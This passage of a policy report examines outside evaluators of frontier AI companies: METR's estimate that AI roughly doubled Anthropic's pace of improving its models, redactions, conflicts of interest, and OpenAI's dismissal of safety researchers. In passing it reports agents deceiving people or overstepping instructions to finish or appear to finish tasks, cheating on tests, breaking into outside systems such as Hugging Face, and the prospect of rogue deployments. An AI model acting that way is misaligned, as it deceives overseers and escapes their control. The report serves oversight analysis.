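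OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was opening some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that the pilot doesn't deliver what Altman promised in September. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. A lack of standards is a good reason for starting with a small pilot, but not for delivering less than he promised. Mowshowitz also concluded that the pilot falls short, but he welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and all four organisations are credible. The access may still grow, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

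### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

In the most detailed embedded assessment so far, evaluators examined how much faster Anthropic improves its models now that AI does much of the work. If each model helps to build a better successor, progress could become too fast for overseers to check.

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for analysing data. METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*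 that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Method | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
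| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Adding models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A speed of 2 means Anthropic's models improve as much in one year as they used to in two. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR isn't sure why adding other developers' models lowers the estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for such tests. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which would make any later increase look larger. The tests cover tasks with clear goals and gradable answers, so they may not reflect progress on messier work.

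Most, but not all, of the METR team accepted the overall estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old speed without AI's help. One researcher reported trying far more ideas because AI had shortened the day or two each one used to take, while another thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

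Anthropic's staff also said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That sounds inconsistent with a doubling, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had no part in the assessment, shows how both could be true. In a simplified model, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power. Doubling overall progress would therefore require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power grows no faster than before, then

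labour speed-up = (algorithm speed-up)²

which gives a range of 2² to 3², or 4 to 9. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the required speed-up at around 10. The agreement with the polls is striking but could be luck, since the polls counted emoji reactions and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

### What Anthropic already knew

Little of this would have surprised Anthropic. In a public report in August, it described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up was plausibly already past 2. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that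 "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but said the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. Cotra read METR's later findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Days before METR published, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

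Cotra's reading may be right, but METR measured the speed-up against Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace. If the earlier period was unusually slow, Anthropic could be moving at twice that average without having doubled its fastest sustained pace.

METR's main contribution here was to make public a risk that insiders already knew about. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Critics who worry about echo chambers mostly hope that outside evaluators will discover risks a company's staff have missed. The public may need disclosure of known risks just as much, because management can understand a danger but describe it too gently or decide to accept it.

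### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR could publish its conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so, and published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of its forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow it down.

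*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is perhaps the most important claim in the assessment for anyone worried about runaway progress, but METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and McCandlish conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. The reason is a serious one, because a detailed account of how Anthropic improves its algorithms would help any rival, and speeding up rivals would itself harm safety. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's profits and reputation, and Anthropic alone decides what to remove, so an outsider can't tell which motive lay behind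 any particular cut.

Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the split would have been a good test of how seriously the company takes safety, and METR could only report that the check hadn't happened.

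METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether under the older terms, but it removed nothing and asked only for minor changes. When METR later saw far more, much more of its evidence was redacted. A promise of deep access is therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn.

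### Things that insiders had missed

Jurkovic and colleagues guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some of their concern came from examples in the private version of the report, which Anthropic's staff already knew about. METR added a less favourable interpretation of evidence that insiders had already collected.

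A clearer case of an error that insiders overlooked comes from February 2026, when Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to support much of a conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

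One miscounted answer is a small mistake, though it can matter in a small survey. Later events gave more support to METR's broader criticism that Anthropic had considered the danger of AI fully automating research but had missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed it up first. By the autumn, Anthropic was close to, and possibly past, its own threshold for that kind of acceleration.

Outsiders can also help without finding anything themselves. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth incident, from January. They then searched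 about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found nothing else as serious. Without METR's request, Anthropic might not have looked again.

Outside tests at Anthropic and OpenAI also found gaps in internal monitoring. METR describes these gaps as novel, so the companies' own staff had probably missed them.

These cases support the idea that outsiders catch some things insiders overlook. But they are a biased sample, because nobody publishes the mistakes that staff correct before an evaluator arrives. The insiders who tested GPT-6 Astra found attacks that outside firms had missed, and Anthropic found its first three incidents itself. A fairer comparison would give an inside team and an outside team the same records and the same amount of time.

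### Four companies and a silent exit

In its widest assessment, from February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI.

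METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* organises the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents often deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

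The companies already knew some of this, since they had privately told METR about some of the incidents behind it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But each company presumably knew little about private incidents at the others, while METR could see all four. METR also caught agents cheating in its own tests. The resulting warning was public by the end of May. OpenAI had taken part in the exercise, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face in July. A company can't use a general warning, even an accurate one, to identify which of its thousands of agents to stop.

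METR has been unusually open about the concessions it made for this access. The companies couldn't veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier deals. But any company could withdraw before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have told readers. So outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. If companies leave when the findings look bad, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

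The companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says it made these choices partly because it needs good relations with them. All four companies had volunteered, and without these concessions fewer might have taken part, or perhaps none. As a result, readers got a picture of the industry but learned little about which company was doing worst.

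### Verdicts and evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, and not simply give a company a pass or a fail. Cotra finds most companies' claims about the loss of control over AI too vague to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would undermine human control, so an evaluator who certifies such a claim is offering an opinion, and other scientists need the evidence to judge it.

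Publication would also let companies copy one another's safety methods, which they can rarely discuss in private because they compete. It would bring in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain than employees from moving fast. And it would expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, whose failings a confident verdict could otherwise conceal.

In the acceleration assessment, METR published enough about the test scores for readers to learn that other methods give values from 1.1 to 2.9, so a sceptic can argue for the lower end. But Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted, so readers can only decide whether to trust METR on that point.

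Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and that companies need some redactions. In its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR described its methods but did not publish the code or the prompts it had given to AI models. Cotra still thinks an attentive reader could interpret the findings about as well as METR could. The harder disagreement with Anthropic is over what happens when rivals read the evidence. Every company should copy a better way to train honest models, but cautious people may not want to spread a faster way to train powerful ones. Evidence about acceleration is largely about faster training, so the case for publishing it in full is weaker than for evidence about safeguards.

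Companies could publish more than they do. They could give rounded figures, or release details a year later, when rivals would gain less from them. Anthropic could also let a second organisation read everything METR saw and announce whether it agreed with METR's conclusions. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but would no longer depend on one team's judgement. The second opinion would be worth much less if both teams had the same training, friends and assumptions about AI.

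## Whether outside evaluators are independent

When a company removes evidence from an evaluator's report, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement. They have reason to do so only if evaluators share fewer incentives and assumptions with the company than its own staff do, which is the third premise of the argument for outsiders. Two critics doubt this premise. In September 2026 SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. In November the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman extended the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent testing and includes METR and Transluce.

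### Free tokens and business partners

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from frontier companies' employees. It does accept free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. Gyges estimates that METR could resell them for many millions of dollars, and concludes that an organisation that depends on such gifts is not financially independent.

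An evaluator has to use a model to test it, but METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which makes them a subsidy. METR could probably pay for some of them itself, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

Other evaluators do more business with the companies. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in it. One evaluator it has chosen is Accenture, a consultancy that announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to its clients. More than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition, though it is so large that the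 partnership may bring in only a small share of its revenue.

The forum's conditions also rule out any payment that depends on the findings. They allow an ordinary fee, but even a fixed fee can depend on the findings in practice if the company decides whom to hire next year.

### Access that a company can withdraw

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. METR's staff know that Anthropic can ask them to leave, whereas a bank can't opt out of its supervisors. METR has more to lose from a quarrel, because it needs access to do the work its donors pay for, while Anthropic can find another evaluator.

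METR admits that this affects its work. In its study of four companies, it set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. METR (2026) took no money for its September 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5.1, but it still relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

There is some evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic and keep its access. On October 20, 2026, it published a harsh review of Anthropic's case on misalignment while other METR staff were working inside the company, and those staff went on to finish their assessment. However, Anthropic had announced METR's new access only five days earlier, and expelling it so soon would have looked bad. A finding that threatened to delay a profitable launch would be a harder test of whether Anthropic tolerates criticism.

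### Job moves

People move between the companies and the evaluators. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, as Axios reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled fund is one of METR's donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) treats Hedley's career as typical of the forum's members.

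Evaluators who used to work at the company know where to look for problems, though they may be reluctant to find fault with systems they helped to build. Evaluators who hope to work there are more worrying, since the company can pay far more than a nonprofit and hasn't yet decided whether to hire them. One member of the METR team that assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, but it would have been better to take that person off the assessment.

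### Friendships, a marriage and a shared office

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges believes the same rule would probably require METR to stop assessing Anthropic. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results.

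One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A METR spokesperson told Axios that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. METR published its report on August 26, and the Foundation announced the appointment on September 9. Filling a board seat usually takes longer than two weeks, so the date the talks began would be more informative than the appointment date.

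Friendships matter most when an evaluator has to accuse someone, which is what worried the judge in the Oracle case. An evaluator can write that a safety test was too weak without blaming anybody, but investigating an incident may mean deciding which employee ignored a warning. Evaluators who share an office with that employee should leave the decision to a colleague who doesn't.

### Common donors and beliefs

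Much of the money for AI safety research comes from a few donors, some of whom have also invested in AI companies. Gyges traces one set of these ties through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its main funders invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. It later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the RAND money would go, but admits having no proof.

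METR's own list of supporters contains similar links. It includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in the same round.

In Bak-Coleman's view, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an evaluator of BP and Shell funded by a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". Probably no one would without knowing more. But a donor who cared only about protecting an investment would be unlikely to pay people to look for its faults, unless the donor wanted friends to do it instead of a regulator. Neither critic has shown that a donor changed a finding.

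Sharing beliefs with the companies' safety staff may compromise evaluators' independence more than money does. Many people in both groups have links to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and took up the risk of an AI catastrophe early. They are likely to worry about similar dangers and trust similar tests, so their errors could be correlated even if every evaluator were honest.

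That shared outlook needn't favour the companies. Bak-Coleman dismisses warnings that AI is poised to destroy humanity as "crank claims". Someone who agrees would expect METR and the companies to exaggerate what the models can do, and that mistake would make METR look tough. Whether or not the outlook favours the companies, a second evaluator from the same circle may add little, because it could make the same mistakes.

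### The forum's standard and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set rules for independence in a written standard, AEF-1, which includes a checklist that evaluators complete. Under the standard, the company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose any potential conflict of interest relevant to the work. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio have begun to use it.

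In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on December 3, Bak-Coleman alleges five gaps.

| Subject | What AEF-1 covers | What Bak-Coleman thinks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Evaluation staff who work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |
| Competitors | Disclosure of a competitor's shares in the evaluator | Control of the evaluator by a competitor |
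| Personal ties | Shares held by close family, such as a spouse | Other relatives, friends and colleagues |
| Future access | No specific question | An evaluator's wish to be invited back |
| Donors | Financial control by the company | Donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies |

The clearest gap concerns employment, and the forum could easily close it. AEF-1's checklist covers only simultaneous work, whereas the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR could therefore answer "No" for the assessor who was discussing a job with Anthropic. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its study of four companies, including OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the study's checklist did not show his earlier job at OpenAI.

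Goodfire illustrates a gap in AEF-1's rules on evaluators' ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

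Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question on the checklist would reveal these conflicts. The general duty to disclose arguably covers all of them, and METR disclosed the job talks although the checklist did not require it. But a general duty works best for evaluators who are already careful. A specific question is harder to overlook, and it is easier to prove that someone answered it falsely.

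### How evaluators answer the critics

METR's conflict-of-interest policy goes further than the checklist. Its staff must write down every potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks METR fails this test. Reasonable people could disagree, but METR has published many of the facts its critics use against it, and few companies or evaluators have disclosed as much about themselves.

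METR has also been modest about what its work can establish. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, called those early tests informal pilots, and said it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. A good result from METR was therefore no assurance that a model was safe. More recently, Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, has warned that the science is too young for talk of "verifying" and "auditing".

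This is a better defense of METR than of the companies. Amodei himself compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors and proposed that they verify a company's safety commitments. If METR is doing exploratory science, Anthropic can't cite METR's presence as proof that somebody is enforcing the rules.

The companies and safety officials also reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judge frontier models. That is a good reason to hire former insiders, but it doesn't justify letting someone who is negotiating for a job help write the evaluation's conclusions.

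Gyges also thinks METR is far too small for the job. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Even independent evaluators could check only a small part of what such a company does, and they would need its staff to tell them which part to check.

### Honest auditors in Gujarat

No one has run an experiment on how evaluators' independence affects their findings about AI. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court order required many polluting plants to hire private auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

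The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. A second team visited some of the plants soon after the audit to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when in fact 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This modest reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

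Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one. Much of the dishonesty therefore came from the terms of the job, and the regulator didn't have to find unusually honest auditors. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as state policy.

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | Evaluations of frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Absent. Companies choose their evaluators |
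| Pay from a common pool | Partly present. METR lives on donations, but no industry-wide pool exists |
| Repeat measurements by a second team | Rare. A second team seldom sees the same private evidence |
| Bonuses for accuracy | Absent |
| A regulator that can punish bad results | Mostly absent |

The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. METR refuses company money, but this matches only part of one reform, and the company still chooses its evaluator.

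The comparison with the auditors in Gujarat has limits. An inspector can measure smoke again the next day and compare it with a legal limit, but two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its overseers. And no one has caught METR inventing results, which the Gujarat auditors did routinely. A second team could still repeat the more mechanical parts of an evaluation by rerunning tests, recounting incidents or rereading a random sample of the transcripts.

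### Bank examiners and the Beim report

Amodei's comparison with banking is right about where evaluators sit, but it leaves out the law, which gives bank examiners and their agencies powers that METR does not have. Federal examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it and remove its executives. Obstructing an examination is a crime. Senior examiners must also generally wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised.

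Gyges overstates bank regulators' power in writing that they will send wrongdoers to prison, which is up to prosecutors and courts. But examiners can compel a bank to act, whereas METR has to rely on embarrassing a company. It can do this because it is free to publish its conclusions, while examiners' findings about a bank are generally confidential.

Examiners became too friendly with banks despite having legal powers. After the financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture in which staff deferred too much to the banks, sought consensus, and feared speaking up. One employee told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

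Beim relied on interviews conducted after a disaster, when people tend to see warning signs everywhere, so the report can't show how much harm the deference did. But the supervisors it described deferred even though they had secure public salaries and legal authority, and an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill has more reason to defer. Beim recommended hiring people willing to challenge the consensus, even if some might be disruptive.

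### Who chooses the auditor by law

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the duty falls on developers, they will presumably choose and pay their auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Until the audits begin, companies are bound only by their promises. In a White House accord, Anthropic and others pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but this pledge also lets the companies choose them.

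The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. The company appoints these evaluators, and nothing in the code relieves it of paying them. It may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

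Under a stronger provision of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do it, so the company doesn't choose its reviewer. Some of those experts may be familiar, though, since METR already has a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control over AI.

### Ways to loosen the ties

A public body could assign evaluators. Illinois, for example, could keep a list of qualified organisations and choose one at random for each audit, and a company could object only to a specific conflict of interest. This would remove an evaluator's main reason to please the company. But the list would be short at first, and a government that wants early access to powerful models has its own interests.

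Developers could also pay into a common pool. If the six large American developers each contributed $10 million a year, the pool would receive $60 million a year, a little less than METR raised in six months. Someone other than the developers would also need to assign the evaluators, because developers could otherwise choose lenient ones. Banks already pay fees to the agencies that supervise them, and in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a federal supervisor with a reputation for leniency by changing its legal form. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis.

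Rotating evaluators would limit friendships between them and the company's staff. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, but five years covers many generations of AI models, so evaluators would need to move sooner. Departing evaluators would take their knowledge of the company's systems with them, and a new team could spend much of its first few months learning how those systems work. Replacing half the team each year would keep some of that knowledge.

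Companies could also let competitors test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and in September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's. Axios reported that some people thought Musk's idea was unlikely to happen because the competition is so fierce. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to report them, but no company will show it the confidential training information that METR sees.

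Rivalry between evaluators would be easier to arrange. The forum already wants companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. A company, or preferably a public body, could hire a second team from outside the usual circle of evaluators to recheck a random sample of the first team's work. The second team could be government scientists, a contractor like Booz Allen, or academics who share Bak-Coleman's doubts.

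## Why outsiders need insiders who can speak

A second team of evaluators can recheck only the records it knows about, and someone inside the company usually has to point those out. Outside directors have the same problem, since they learn of most dangers only when an employee reports them. The case for outside oversight therefore depends on insiders. One could even argue that a company should protect its own safety staff and let them do the checking instead.

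### What insiders do better

Insiders usually see a failure first. OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' messages and forbidden internet access about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had attacked it. Before Anthropic's staff began gathering material for METR, they had already found three of the four incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems.

Insiders also understand what they see. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, had studied why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Few outside directors could follow that work without weeks of teaching. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research had six days when OpenAI let them look into the Hugging Face break-in.

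Insiders can also act faster. An engineer with the right permissions can halt a test the same afternoon, while part-time directors first have to hear of the problem, meet and work out what it means. And a company can show its own staff everything. Anthropic cut most of METR's best evidence from a published assessment for fear of helping rivals, but an employee could show the board all of it.

In 2002 the outside directors of the telephone company WorldCom learned of an accounting fraud from an insider. Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit, had uncovered $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses that the company had recorded as investments. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed them. WorldCom's finance chief asked Cooper to put off the audit, but she took the matter to the outside director who chaired the audit committee, and the board dismissed the finance chief that June.

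Outsiders can sometimes discover a failure without an insider's help, but only if it leaves traces outside the company. Independent researchers were able to reveal that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site because the agents left traces there. The company had reportedly known about the hijacking for months. If a model deceives its testers inside the company, the public has no such traces to find.

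### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI alleged that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later alleged a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*) but has not published the details. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

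The researchers replied a week later in their open letter and in separate posts.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Monitoring models' reasoning; METR's technical contact on the Hugging Face break-in | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation |
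| Mikita Balesni | Alignment tests; work with other companies on keeping models possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details and checked with managers |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe | Accessing an executive's email | Had permission for recruiting, later asked IT to remove the access, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

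Korbak says that OpenAI gave its reason orally and put nothing in writing. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that all three employees had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work with evaluators was part of the complaint. Yet OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face in its explanation to Forlini. METR declined to comment.

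The two sides also disagree about the motive. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Neither side has published evidence that would settle this. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, since employers seldom discuss why they dismissed someone, and the details may be secret. The researchers have told the public more, but they are describing their own conduct. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have followed usual practice at the time while breaking a written policy that few people had enforced.

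The three also denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about a new model architecture that is harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such architectures. So even they accept that some disclosures harm safety, and OpenAI must be able to dismiss people who make them.

### A letter to three safety bodies

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They chose these three because they believed that all were responsible for overseeing safety and that the dismissals affected that work. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with safety organisations.

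The committee was the most useful of the three recipients. Management appoints the Safety Advisory Group, so the group would have had to question the people who choose its members. The committee's members don't work for OpenAI, and some of their fellow directors may know some of the facts firsthand, because the letter says Balesni's work with other companies went ahead in discussion with board members and senior executives.

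OpenAI replied by releasing an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." No public record shows that any of the three bodies answered the letter, questioned its writers or reviewed the dismissals. The committee may have done all of this in private, but that would do little to reassure employees who never heard about it.

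The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict evaluators' access. In November, OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations inside access, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised. No public evidence connects those terms with the dismissals.

The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose *n* employees know of a danger, and each has a probability *p* of telling an outside director, whatever the others do. The chance that the director hears of it is

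1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten employees know of a danger and each has a 10% chance of telling a director, the director has a 65% chance of hearing about it. If an alarming dismissal cuts each employee's chance of speaking up to 2%, the director's chance falls to 18%. If only two employees know, the same cut lowers the director's chance from 19% to 4%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a measurement of how frightened OpenAI's staff are. But one dismissal can make everyone more cautious at once, so a large staff is less of a protection than it seems. A clear rule about what employees may say would help, even a strict one, because they could speak freely about anything it allows.

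### Leaving in protest

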